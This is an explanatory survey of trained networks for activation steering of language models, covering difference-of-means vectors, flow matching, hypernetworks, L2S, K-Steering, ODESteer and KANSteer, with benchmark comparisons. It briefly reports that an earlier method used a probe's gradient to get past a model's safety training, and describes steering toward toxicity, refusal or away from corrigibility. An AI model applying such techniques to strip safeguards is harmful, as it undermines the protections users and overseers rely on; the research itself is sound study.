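# Trained networks that steer language models: flow matching, hypernetworks and small MLPs

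## What activation steering is, and what a trained steering network adds

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing the model's internal state while it runs. The weights, the numbers set by training, stay frozen. Prompting, by contrast, changes the input text, and fine-tuning trains the weights further on examples of the wanted behaviour. The standard steering edit adds one fixed vector at one layer. Since 2025, several research groups have replaced that vector with the output of a trained network, so that the edit can vary with the prompt, the token or a written description of the goal. Researchers still disagree about how well such networks handle goals they were not trained on, and how much they differ from fine-tuning.

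### The residual stream and the steering vector

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then adds to each vector, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the "residual stream". At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back in. Nothing processes the stream between layers, so a layer's output stays available to all later layers unless one of them deletes it.

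This design makes steering easy. Call the vector that the stream holds for one token at one layer an activation, and write it h. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can add a second vector to h, and the later layers will read the sum just as they would read an ordinary layer's output. The operation is

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and the number α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the other way. This is additive steering.

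The vector v is the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted a model's activations on the prompt "Hate" from its activations on "Love". Adding the difference to the model's activations on an angry opening line made the continuation affectionate. With a vector for weddings, added at the best layer of the older model GPT-2-XL, over 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, against about 2% without it. Turner and colleagues compare such vectors to "virtual bias terms", since a bias term, like v, is a constant added whatever the input.

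One pair of prompts gives a noisy vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs. Both members of a pair hold the same multiple-choice question, and they differ only in the final letter, which picks either the answer that shows the behaviour or the answer that shows its opposite. The steering vector is the mean of the differences:

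v = (1/n) Σ (a⁺ − a⁻)

with a⁺ and a⁻ the activations at the answer letter. Averaging the differences gives the same vector as subtracting the two averages, hence the usual name, difference of means. Because the question is identical on both sides, most of what is peculiar to it cancels. The method needs no gradient training, and a vector takes less than five minutes on one GPU.

On Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept being changed) at strength 1 raised the average probability of the answer matching that behavior from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) slightly lowered the probability of the matching answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, the opposite of the intended effect. Panickssery and colleagues found that larger multipliers degraded the quality of free-form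 text, so they kept the multiplier α within a modest range.

### Where one vector falls short

Additive steering shifts the activations at every token of every prompt by the same amount, αv. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that α alone doesn't determine how strongly the steered model will show a behaviour, because the formula doesn't account for how much of that behaviour is already present in a given context.

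In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of steering on individual inputs, whereas earlier work had mostly reported averages. They tested two chat models on 40 multiple-choice datasets, varying α from −1.5 to 1.5 and tracking the gap between the model's raw scores for the two answers. They called the slope of this gap against α "steerability". For every behaviour, the slope varied widely across inputs and was negative for some, meaning the vector pushed the model away from the behaviour. On several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half the inputs.

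Some of this was due to the format of the answers. The same vector often worked better when the wanted answer was "Yes" or had a particular letter, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced letters and words in the data they used to extract the vector. This is a reason to expect less from richer edits, because a network trained on the same contrast pairs could learn the same format biases and would have more capacity to do so.

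Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared 36 datasets of this kind and found that steering was more reliable when the individual differences a⁺ − a⁻ pointed in similar directions and when the positive and negative activations were more cleanly separated along v. Braun concludes that a straight-line shift is too simple a function for behaviours whose internal representation is not close to a line. The evidence is correlational, though, and other explanations fit it. Tan and colleagues suggest that an unsteerable dataset may be too small or poorly made, or may combine several behaviours that the model represents separately.

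*TruthFlow* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct argument for fitting an edit to each prompt. For each question in a set, it plots an arrow from Llama-2-7b-chat's activations on a wrong answer to its activations on a right one. Many arrows roughly follow the average direction, but others do not. The plot reduces thousands of dimensions to two, and Wang and colleagues warn that each difference mixes truthfulness with whatever else is specific to the question. The scatter would be expected if each question has its own best correction, but also if all questions share one correction obscured by noise.

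### Five ways to enrich an edit

Additive steering is the simplest case of a steering map, meaning any function that takes an activation and returns an edited one. A designer can enrich it in five ways:

- The edit can depend on the input, so that a different prompt or activation gets a different shift.
- It can differ by token, so that positions within one text get different shifts.
- It can be nonlinear in the activation: doubling the deviation of h from some reference point need not double its effect on the edit.
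- It can take several steps, each computed from the result of the step before.
- It can come from a written goal, so that a new goal needs only a new sentence and no new set of examples.

These properties are separate, and a method can have any one of them with few of the others, though discussions of "adaptive" or "nonlinear" steering tend to treat them as one. For example, removing a direction is a common edit that subtracts from h its component along v. The edit depends on the input and differs by token, but it is linear. The table lists some simple cases, where g is a trained nonlinear network and v is a vector of length 1.

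| Edit | Depends on input | Differs by token | Nonlinear in h | Several steps | From a written goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h + αv | no | no | no | no | no |
| h − (h·v)v | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| h + αg(prompt), computed once | yes | no | no, once the prompt is fixed | no | no |
| h + g(h) | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| h + g(h), applied repeatedly | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| h + g(written goal) | no | no | no | no | yes |

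Adding αv/10 ten times is the same as adding αv once, so a multi-step method is worth its extra computation only if the direction changes along the way. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) formulates its multi-step method so that additive steering is the special case where the velocity is constant.

The last row of the table is the simplest use of a hypernetwork, a network whose output serves as the parameters of another network. In one formula,

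θ = H(t)

where t describes a task and θ is the set of parameters for it. Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HYPERSTEER*, take t to be a written steering instruction s, optionally together with the user's prompt x, and let θ be a single steering vector, so that h′ = h + H(s, x). Their H is a transformer, and it can be as nonlinear as one likes in the words of the instruction. When it reads the instruction alone, the edit to the activation is still a constant shift, the same for every prompt and token. The hypernetwork improves the supply of vectors: difference of means needs a fresh batch of examples for each concept, whereas a hypernetwork can return a vector for a concept it never met in training. It does nothing to cure the weaknesses of a constant shift unless it also reads x.

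### Flow matching

Steering networks that work in several steps mostly borrow their form from flow matching, a technique for generating data such as images. *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (2022) and *Flow Straight and Fast* (Liu, Gong and Liu, 2022) present closely related versions of it. The goal is to learn a velocity field whose flow carries one distribution, the source, to another, the target (*Flow Matching Guide and Code*, 2024). A velocity field is a function that gives the direction and speed at which a point should move, depending on its position and the time. Liu and colleagues used flow matching to turn random noise into pictures of cats, and pictures of human faces into cat faces. In steering, the source might be activations recorded during wrong answers, and the target might be activations recorded during right ones.

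Training starts from a sample x of the source and a sample y of the target, joined by a straight line:

z_t = (1 − t)x + ty, with t running from 0 to 1.

At t = 0 the point sits at x, at t = 1 it sits at y, and in between it moves with constant velocity y − x. The network v receives only the time t and the current position z_t, and training adjusts it to predict that velocity by minimising the squared error

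∫₀¹ E ‖(y − x) − v(t, z_t)‖² dt

where E is the average over pairs (x, y). Each training step draws a pair, picks a random t between 0 and 1, computes z_t, and nudges the network towards y − x.

The error normally cannot reach zero, because many lines can pass through the same point at the same time and the network has no way to tell which one it is on. Under squared error the best single guess at a varying quantity is its average. If lines with velocities 1 and 5 meet equally often at a point, a guess c costs (1 − c)² + (5 − c)², which is smallest at c = 3. The same holds everywhere, so the function that minimises the objective is

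v(t, z) = E[ y − x | z_t = z ],

the average velocity of all the lines that pass through z at time t. *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) gives the same target in general form, and adds a practical warning: this ideal velocity can grow without limit as t approaches 1, so one may have to stop the flow slightly early.

Generation then needs no y at all. It starts at a source point, z = x at t = 0, and solves the differential equation

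dz/dt = v(t, z)

up to t = 1. Liu and colleagues prove that points moved in this way have, at every time, the same distribution as the points z_t on the straight lines, and so they end up distributed like the target. Single points need not follow their lines. Straight lines may cross, while the paths of a well-behaved differential equation cannot, so where two lines meet the paths bend and exchange destinations. The guarantee is therefore about whole populations. It does not promise that a given x arrives at the particular y it had as a partner in training, which matters for steering, where the aim is to correct this prompt's activation and not merely to produce a plausible one.

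A computer solves the equation approximately. The simplest method is to take N Euler steps, each a short move in the current direction:

z ← z + (1/N) v(k/N, z), for k = 0, 1, …, N − 1.

A one-dimensional case shows how this works. Let x come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let y come, independently, from one with mean 4 and standard deviation 2. For normal distributions the average has a closed form, so no network is needed:

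v(t, z) = 4 + (5t − 1)(z − 4t) / ((1 − t)² + 4t²).

The exact flow maps a starting point x to 4 + 2x, so from x = 1 it should end at 6. Three Euler steps go as follows.

| Time t | Position z | Velocity v(t, z) | Position after a step of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 2/3 | 3.5 | 5.03 | 5.18 |

With one step the end point is 4, and with two steps it is 4.8. More steps bring it closer to 6, because the path curves upward and each straight step undershoots the curve.

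At t = 0 the velocity is the average of y given x, minus x, so one full step lands exactly on the average of y given x. In the example x and y are independent, so that average is 4 for every start and one step moves the whole population to a single point. If the same source and target are instead paired so that y is always 4 + 2x, the lines never cross. The starting velocity at x = 1 is then 5, and one step lands on 6 with no error. Liu and colleagues use this by training a second flow on pairs that the first flow produced, which straightens the paths until one step gives good images. In steering, a one-step flow is ordinary regression that predicts the average corrected activation from the current one. Extra steps can improve on that only where several different outcomes fit the same starting point.

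The Euler formula can also be used with different training objectives. Jin and colleagues use it but train their velocity field on the quality of the generated text, with no lines between x and y.

### AxBench and its score

Most results for steering networks that read a written goal come from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning on a large number of concepts. It uses the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, open models from Google. The concepts are short descriptions, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a feature of program code, taken from automatic labels for directions inside those models. Wu and colleagues concede that such labels lean towards particular words and miss more abstract ideas. The standard set has 500 concepts for each steered layer, with 144 training examples per concept, and a larger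 set covers about 16,000 concepts. Later papers on hypernetworks and flows use the larger set for training and distinguish held-in concepts, which appeared in training, from held-out concepts, which did not. The test prompts are new in both cases.

To test a method, Wu and colleagues steer the model towards a concept while it answers ten ordinary instructions. An AI judge marks each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it expresses the concept, how well it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), and also runs from 0 to 2. Marks of 2, 1 and 2 give 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, where a plain average would give 1.67. If any mark is 0, the score is 0, so when the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge, an answer that is full of the bridge but doesn't address the question scores 0, as does an otherwise perfect answer that never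 mentions the bridge.

These methods recur as baselines:

- DiffMean is additive steering with a difference-of-means vector.
- ReFT-r1 learns one direction per concept, with a joint objective of detecting the concept and making the model produce it. Jin and colleagues class it as adaptive, but the dependence on the input operates during training. At test time Wu and colleagues add the learned vector just as they do for DiffMean.
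- LoReFT learns an edit to activations that is confined to a small subspace and depends linearly on the activation. Wu and colleagues nonetheless count it as fine-tuning.
- RePS trains an intervention with a preference objective, which favours responses that show the concept over responses that do not.
- LoRA fine-tunes a model by adding small trainable matrices to its frozen weight matrices.
- SFT, supervised fine-tuning, trains all the weights on responses that show the concept.

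The prompting baseline is stronger than its name suggests. A language model writes a tailored prompt for each concept, and that prompt goes in front of the instruction. Steering methods had an advantage of their own, since Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths per concept, chose the best on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. Prompting still came out ahead:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Average of all layers tested |
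|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| SFT | 0.714 | not run | 0.676 (2B only) |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.165 |

Prompting has only a narrow lead on the smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, and LoReFT scored slightly higher than prompting at layer 10 (0.701 to 0.698). The lead is wide on the larger model, mostly because that model follows prompts much better. A steering method's margin over prompting therefore depends a good deal on the base model, and prompting is easier to beat on Gemma-2-2B.

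The last row concerns sparse autoencoders, networks that learn without labels to split activations into many separate directions. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that Wu and colleagues understated how well these networks perform, and report scores close to LoRA's once a supervised procedure selects and labels the directions. This moves sparse autoencoders up the ranking but not to the top, because LoRA itself scored well below prompting. Wu and colleagues' finding that prompting works best dates from January 2025 and covers only the methods they tested. Jin and colleagues claim that their system FLAS, a learned multi-step map conditioned on a written concept, has since overturned that finding.

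## Small networks that choose the steering direction for each input

A single fixed vector is hardest to justify for goals such as safety, where the right behaviour depends on the request. A safe model declines to explain how to break into somebody's bank account, but it can discuss how to invest some savings and suggest a financial adviser. One "safety" vector has to cover both requests, and the average of the shifts they need may suit neither.

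A small network can make the steering vector depend on the input in two ways. It can read an activation and output a steering vector, or it can score how well the activation fits the goal, and the edit then moves the activation in the direction that raises the score fastest. Both networks learn from activations collected beforehand, so training doesn't require backpropagation through the base model and takes little compute.

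When such a network beats a fixed vector, the reason is often unclear. The best direction may vary nonlinearly with the input. The direction may instead stay constant while the best strength, or even the sign, varies. Or the task may combine several goals whose vectors interfere when averaged. Separating these explanations requires controls, such as a linear network trained on the same data, and most of the experiments below lack them.

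### L2S: predicting the vector

*Learning to Steer* (Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues, 2025) introduces L2S, a network of the first design. L2S steers LLaVA-v1.5, a model that takes an image and a text question and answers in text.

The training targets come from prompting. For each training question X, Parekh and colleagues write two continuations, one showing the wanted behaviour and one the unwanted. For a question about a crime, one continuation treats the activity as harmful and the other treats it as safe. For a legal, financial or medical question, one continuation sends the user to a human expert and the other leaves the matter to an AI. They append each continuation to the question, run the model on both texts, and record the activation of the last token at a middle layer. The target is the difference:

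z_X = h⁺(X) − h⁻(X)

Difference of means would average these vectors over all questions, whereas L2S keeps them separate. Adding αz_X to the activations already steers the model. Parekh and colleagues call this method P2S ("prompt-to-steer"), but it requires knowing in advance which behaviour suits each question, so they treat it as an oracle, a reference that nobody could use in practice.

L2S predicts the vector instead. Its network g reads c_X, the activation of the last token of the question, before the model has written any of its answer:

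g(c) = D tanh(Wc + b) + d

An activation in this model has 4,096 entries. The matrix W compresses them to 100 numbers, the tanh function squashes each of those into the range from −1 to 1, and the matrix D expands the 100 numbers back to 4,096. Training minimises the squared error

E ‖z_X − g(c_X)‖²

over the training questions. In practice, Parekh and colleagues add an absolute-error term and a cosine-similarity term, which generalised marginally better. The edit to every token of the answer is then

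h′ = h + αg(c_X).

The network runs once per question, so the shift varies between questions but is the same for every token of one answer. For the safety task, L2S reads layer 30 and edits layer 15. It can read a later layer than it edits because the model runs the whole question through all its layers before L2S edits the first token.

Each of the 100 columns of the output layer D is a direction in activation space, and the 100 squashed numbers set the weight of each column. The predicted vector is a constant plus the weighted sum of these columns, so every question uses the same 100 directions. Parekh and colleagues initialise D with a basis extracted from the training vectors by matrix factorisation, which made training more stable than a random start. The first layer then only has to learn the weights. The network has about 0.8 million parameters, and training on one GPU takes 10 to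 20 seconds for the safety task and about a minute for the hallucination task.

### What L2S gained over a fixed vector

The safety test uses MMSafetyBench, which has 1,531 questions that pair harmless text with an image naming a dangerous or sensitive activity. Nine of the twelve scenarios concern illegal or harmful acts. The other three concern legal, financial and health advice, where the model should refer the user to an expert. Parekh and colleagues trained on 80% of the questions and tested on the rest.

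They compared L2S with two fixed vectors. One is the mean of all the targets z_X. The other uses the harmful-or-safe contrast for every question, whatever its topic, and averages the results. They also tested a random vector of the same length to measure the effect of an arbitrary disturbance. Each method ran at the strength that worked best while losing less than 10% of the unsteered model's response quality. In the table, the unsafe score is the share of answers that a safety classifier flags, averaged over cut-offs from 0.5 upward.

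| Method | Unsafe score (lower is better) | Share referring the user to an expert | Quality (0 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.276 | 0.250 | 6.92 |
| Random vector | 0.183 | 0.224 | 6.36 |
| Mean of all targets | 0.161 | 0.329 | 6.61 |
| Mean of harmful-or-safe contrasts | 0.089 | 0.276 | 6.42 |
| L2S | 0.082 | 0.395 | 6.56 |
| P2S (oracle) | 0.094 | 0.382 | 6.49 |

The random vector alone cuts the unsafe score by a third, so part of every method's effect is plain disruption. L2S scores best in both behaviour columns, but its lead over the harmful-or-safe vector on harm is not statistically significant (p = 0.75 on the underlying probabilities). Its advantage is that it matches that specialised vector on harm and also refers more users to experts, though the evidence for the referral gain is thin. All six referral scores are multiples of 1/76, which suggests that there were 76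 test questions and that L2S referred the user in 30 of them, compared with 25 for the mean of all targets.

Parekh and colleagues also found that target vectors pointed in very similar directions only when they came from the same type of contrast. Since the experiment uses only three types (harmful acts, legal or financial advice, health advice), much of L2S's task is to recognize the type of question. A linear classifier that picks one of three fixed vectors might do as well, but Parekh and colleagues report neither this control nor a linear version of g. Their result supports changing the vector with the kind of request, but it gives no reason to prefer a nonlinear network for choosing the vector. The test questions also come from the same twelve scenarios as the training questions, so the experiment does not show how L2S would handle a new kind of request.

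The hallucination test has a different weakness, which is that its target vectors should nearly cancel when averaged. The benchmark, POPE, asks whether a given object appears in an image, and the correct answer is "yes" for half of the questions. The wanted continuation starts with the correct answer and the unwanted one with the wrong answer, so the target pushes from "no" towards "yes" for half of the questions and the opposite way for the rest. Parekh and colleagues attribute the mean vector's poor results to the variety of objects in the questions, but the cancellation would be enough to explain them.

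| POPE subset | No steering | Mean vector | L2S | P2S (oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.1% | 83.5% | 87.7% | 89.9% |
| Popular | 80.2% | 78.4% | 83.8% | 88.3% |
| Adversarial | 77.0% | 76.2% | 79.2% | 83.4% |

The numbers are accuracies. The subsets differ in how the benchmark picks the absent object, and the adversarial subset is the hardest. (Parekh and colleagues also report F1 scores, but in all but one cell these equal 2a/(1 + a), where a is the accuracy, so they add no information.)

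L2S gains two to four points over the unsteered model. To do so, it must predict the correct answer from an activation, which it learned to do from 70% of the labelled questions in the benchmark. It is in effect a probe (a small classifier trained to read information out of activations) joined to a vector that pushes the model towards the probe's answer. The activations hold information that the unsteered model fails to use. However, a single "yes minus no" vector, multiplied by a positive or negative number that depends on the input, could in principle have the same effect. The gain would then come from adapting strength and sign, with no need to change the direction.

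Parekh and colleagues also had the model describe 500 photographs. L2S lowered two measures of invented objects, from 17.3 to 16.1 and from 52.8 to 51.8. An AI judge preferred the steered description in 64% of cases. This test compared L2S only with the unsteered model, so it does not show whether a fixed vector would have been enough.

### Steering along the gradient of a score

In the second design, the network outputs a number s(h), which should be high when the activation h fits the goal. The edit is

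h′ = h + α∇s(h)

where the gradient ∇s(h) is the direction in which s rises fastest from the point h. Nobody has to supply target vectors, since the vector follows from the scorer. What the scorer needs is labelled activations, such as some from truthful answers and some from false ones.

A short calculation shows when this design differs from additive steering. Let the scorer be linear:

s(h) = w·h + b, so ∇s(h) = w.

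The gradient is the same at every activation, so the edit adds a fixed vector, αw, to h. Splitting the edit into more steps gives the same result.

Many scorers pass the linear score through a sigmoid function, which turns it into a probability p between 0 and 1. If the edit climbs the logarithm of that probability, then

∇ log p(h) = (1 − p(h)) w.

The direction is still w, but the length now depends on the input. If the classifier assigns an activation p = 0.1, the edit adds 0.9w, and if it assigns p = 0.9, the edit adds only 0.1w. Because only its length varies, this edit would be a good control for methods that also vary the direction. Gated linear edits also scale a fixed vector according to the activation.

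With several classes, even a linear classifier can change the direction. If p_j is the probability of class j after the usual normalisation (softmax) and w_j is its weight vector, then

∇ log p_k(h) = w_k − Σ_j p_j(h) w_j,

a mixture of fixed vectors whose proportions depend on h. The dependence on the input thus always comes from a nonlinearity, but the nonlinearity can sit in the function applied to the scores and need not involve a hidden layer.

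Hidden layers let the steering direction vary more with the activation. The hidden units often use ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so at any given activation each unit is either on or off. As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network is linear and its gradient is constant. A scorer with ReLU units therefore amounts to a large collection of fixed vectors, one for each pattern, and the activation determines which one applies. A small edit that doesn't change the pattern is ordinary additive steering with that vector.

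### K-Steering: one classifier for several attributes

*Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) uses such a scorer to steer towards several attributes at once. Its method, K-Steering, trains one classifier with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units and one output per attribute. The classifier is trained on activations at the last token of a text and applied to all tokens at run time. Kirch and colleagues had earlier used the gradient of a nonlinear two-class probe to get past a model's safety training, and K-Steering extends their method to many classes.

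Write g_k(h) for the classifier's raw score for attribute k, T⁺ for the attributes to steer towards, and T⁻ for those to avoid. The score to climb is

s(h) = mean of g_k(h) over T⁺ − mean of g_k(h) over T⁻,

and each step is

h ← h + α_j ∇s(h), with α_j = αγ^j.

Here j is the step index, starting from zero, and the decay rate γ makes later steps smaller. The main experiments use a single step.

Because K-Steering uses raw scores and not probabilities, a linear classifier would give every token the same edit, the average of the target vectors minus the average of the vectors to avoid. Oozeer and colleagues build their fixed-vector baseline the same way, but from differences of means. The K-Steering edit therefore varies from token to token only because its classifier has two hidden layers.

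Oozeer and colleagues also average the score over all n tokens of the text. The classifier scores each token's activation separately, so the gradient at one token depends only on that token's activation, and averaging just divides every edit by n. It doesn't let the edit take the whole sequence into account, contrary to what they argue.

A language model wrote the two sets of test questions. ToneBank has 1,184 questions that suit several conversational tones, such as expert, casual or empathetic. DebateMix has 978 that suit ten rhetorical styles, such as moral framing or demanding that the opponent prove the case. The tests use instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. For each method and each combination of attributes, a binary search finds the largest steering strength α at which an AI judge still rates the text as coherent. Setting the strength separately for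 each method removes one frequent source of unfair comparisons.

The main measure is how much steering raises the probability that a second classifier, applied to the model's final layer, assigns to the target attributes. As a check, an AI judge scored how strongly the steered texts show those attributes. The table gives the classifier's result for OLMo on tones and the judge's scores (0 to 1) averaged over all five model-dataset pairs.

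| Attributes steered at once | Classifier: K-Steering | Classifier: difference of means | Judge: K-Steering | Judge: difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.37 | +0.11 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| 2 | +0.21 | +0.13 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 3 | +0.09 | +0.04 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

K-Steering leads in every row, but its lead shrinks as the number of attributes grows. The lead should grow if the benefit came from combining attributes without interference, which is the method's purpose. Instead, it is largest with one attribute, where there is nothing to combine. With three attributes, the judge scored difference of means higher in three of the five pairs. These were also favourable cases for K-Steering, because Oozeer and colleagues sent the judge the combinations on which the classifier's scores differed most between the two methods.

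Something other than combination therefore explains most of the lead. The cause could be the curvature of the classifier. It could also be that the gradient is longer at some tokens than at others, since the search sets one α for each combination of attributes and does not equalise the length of the edits. Or a classifier's weights could make better directions than a difference of means, which a comparison with a linear classifier would have tested. The measure may also favour K-Steering slightly, because the classifier that judges the result has the same architecture and training recipe as the one that supplies the gradient, although it is trained on different activations. Oozeer and colleagues list the role of nonlinearity among the open questions.

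The gap was smaller in their further experiments. When they steered all layers of the Llama model at once, on six randomly chosen pairs of debate styles, they reported "no clear winner", with both methods usually scoring around 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. K-Steering scored well above the other method on one pair (0.80 to 0.68) and well below it on another (0.59 to 0.79).

Extra steps mostly compensated for a smaller α. Over a narrow range of strengths, three to eight steps scored about the same as a single larger step. With large α, repeated steps soon produced incoherent text. Each step also needs a forward and a backward pass through the classifier for every token, which Oozeer and colleagues say takes several orders of magnitude more computation than adding a vector.

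K-Steering's results are most consistent when it steers towards a single attribute. On questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, it scored higher than difference of means on the classifier's measure when steering towards bias (0.52 to 0.36), refusal (0.43 to 0.37), toxicity (0.52 to 0.41) and unhelpfulness (0.57 to 0.49). On 171 general-knowledge questions from MMLU, K-Steering left the accuracy of OLMo and Llama unchanged to three decimals, while difference of means lowered Llama's accuracy by two to five points.

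Oozeer and colleagues propose a second edit for removing an attribute. With v = ∇s(h), where s is now the score of the attribute to remove, it is

h′ = h − 2 (h·v / v·v) v.

This reflects the activation in the plane at right angles to the gradient, which flips the sign of the component along v. Subtracting the component once would only set it to zero. The edit did better than removing a fixed difference-of-means direction for six of ten debate styles. For tones, removing the fixed direction was usually slightly better, and for the expert tone much better (0.70 versus 0.43).

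### ODESteer: several steps along a learned score

A nonlinear score gives a gradient that changes along the way, and Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ODESTEER*, build a multi-step method on it. They treat additive steering as a single Euler step of the differential equation

dh/dt = v(h), with h(0) the original activation.

The total time T serves as the steering strength. ODESteer gets its velocity by differentiating a score, so unlike a flow-matching network, it doesn't need pairs of source and target points.

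The score comes from control theory, where engineers use a barrier function to keep a system inside a safe region. The function is positive inside the region and negative outside. If the velocity always increases it, the system should move into the region and stay there. Zhao and colleagues take as their barrier the logarithm of a density ratio:

s(h) = log( p₊(h) / p₋(h) )

where p₊ is the distribution of activations from wanted behaviour and p₋ the distribution from unwanted behaviour. The score is positive wherever an activation is more likely to have come from the wanted set. The steering velocity is its gradient, v(h) = ∇s(h).

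Familiar methods drop out as special cases. Suppose both distributions are normal, with means μ₊ and μ₋ and the same spread of 1 in every direction. Then

∇s(h) = −(h − μ₊) + (h − μ₋) = μ₊ − μ₋.

The activation h cancels, leaving the difference of means. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, also estimates the log-density ratio, and the gradient of its estimate is its weight vector θ, also a constant. The activation cancels only if the wanted and unwanted activations have the same spread and shape. Otherwise, the gradient depends on h.

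ODESteer lets the data decide, by fitting

s(h) = w·φ(h) + b

where φ(h) is a list of polynomial features of the activation, such as products of its entries. The score is linear in these features but not in h, so its gradient varies with h. In the Euler form, the edit repeats

h ← h + (T/N) ∇s(h)

ODESteer updates the activation N times, computing a fresh gradient each time. It uses no neural network. Zhao and colleagues prefer classical tools because, in their view, neural steering methods are sensitive to their settings and often generalise poorly. Other methods in the family do use networks. RE-Control, for example, trains a three-layer MLP to predict a reward model's rating from an activation, then follows the gradient of that prediction.

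A two-dimensional example shows what the product terms add. Suppose the wanted activations cluster around (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the unwanted ones around (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both sets have mean (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and gives additive steering no direction to add. The score s(x, y) = xy separates the sets, and its gradient is (y, x). From (1, −0.5), where the score is −0.5, one step of size 1 reaches (0.5, 0.5), with a score of 0.25. Two steps of size 0.5 pass through (0.75, 0) and reach (0.75, 0.375), with a score of 0.28. An activation that starts at (−1, 0.5) moves the opposite way, to (−0.75, −0.375). In this example, nearly all of the benefit comes from varying the direction with the input, not from taking a second step.

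The promise that activations enter the desirable region and remain there may not always hold. Along the exact path the score changes at the rate ‖∇s(h)‖², which is never negative, so the score cannot fall. But it can rise towards a negative limit without ever reaching zero, and it stops rising wherever the gradient vanishes, as at (0, 0) in the example. Zhao and colleagues say that they use a simplified version of the theorem. The region is also estimated from samples. Polynomials grow quickly away from the data they were fitted to, so a long path may raise the estimated score in places where it no longer tracks behaviour.

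In their own tests, Zhao and colleagues report gains over the best one-step steering methods of 5.7% on TruthfulQA, 2.5% on UltraFeedback (a set of rated answers for judging helpfulness) and 2.4% on RealToxicityPrompts, which measures toxic continuations. ODESteer differs from those baselines in its score, the varying length of its edits and its number of steps, so the gains can't be attributed to any one of these differences. Testing the same polynomial score with a single step, and the linear score with a strength that depends on the input, would show which of them matters. Zhao and colleagues steered toward one goal at a time, so the gains probably don't come from combining attributes. An independent comparison of 23 steering methods also includes ODESteer.

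### How curved is the path of a concept?

Scores on steered text only indirectly test whether steering needs to follow a curve. Image generators allow a more direct test, because a prompt can ask for intermediate states. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) used FLUX.1, a text-to-image transformer, and described each concept with five ordered prompts, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily for hair curliness. They generated all five images from the same random noise, so that little but the hair should differ, and recorded what one influential layer adds to the residual stream.

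The three middle states did not lie on the line between the two ends, where they would be if a concept were a straight direction. Butt and colleagues measured the part of each shift that falls off the line, on a scale from 0 (exactly on the line) to 1 (at right angles to it). The middle states always scored above 0.4 and typically above 0.7.

Their method, KANSteer, fits a curve through the five states. An encoder e maps an activation h to one number z, its position along the concept. A decoder γ maps a position back to a point in activation space. Training compares every pair of states i < j and minimises

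Σ ‖γ(z_j) − γ(z_i) − (h_j − h_i)‖², with z_i = e(h_i),

plus a penalty when the positions come out in the wrong order. To steer by an amount α, the method moves along the curve and adds the resulting displacement:

h′ = h + γ(z + α) − γ(z), with z = e(h).

If the curve is a straight line, γ(z) = c + zw, the displacement is αw for every h, which is additive steering. The encoder e and the decoder γ are both Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, whose trainable parts are one-variable functions. The decoder therefore has one learned function of z for each entry of the activation, so the curve's departure from a straight line can be measured.

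The learned curve departs moderately from a straight line. Over the full range of hair curliness, 25% of the variation along the curve is nonlinear, and for facial expression (sobbing to laughing) the share is 14%. Butt and colleagues compared predicted shifts between states with the true shifts by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. KANSteer averaged 0.55 and the linear model 0.37. For hair curliness, KANSteer scored 0.88 and the linear model 0.20. That gap looks too wide for curvature alone to explain. If three-quarters of the variation along the curve is linear, a well-placed line should capture much of the path, so the linear model's 0.20 may partly reflect how it was fitted. On new activations from the fastest version of FLUX.1, the curve failed to account for 47% of the shifts and the line for 62%.

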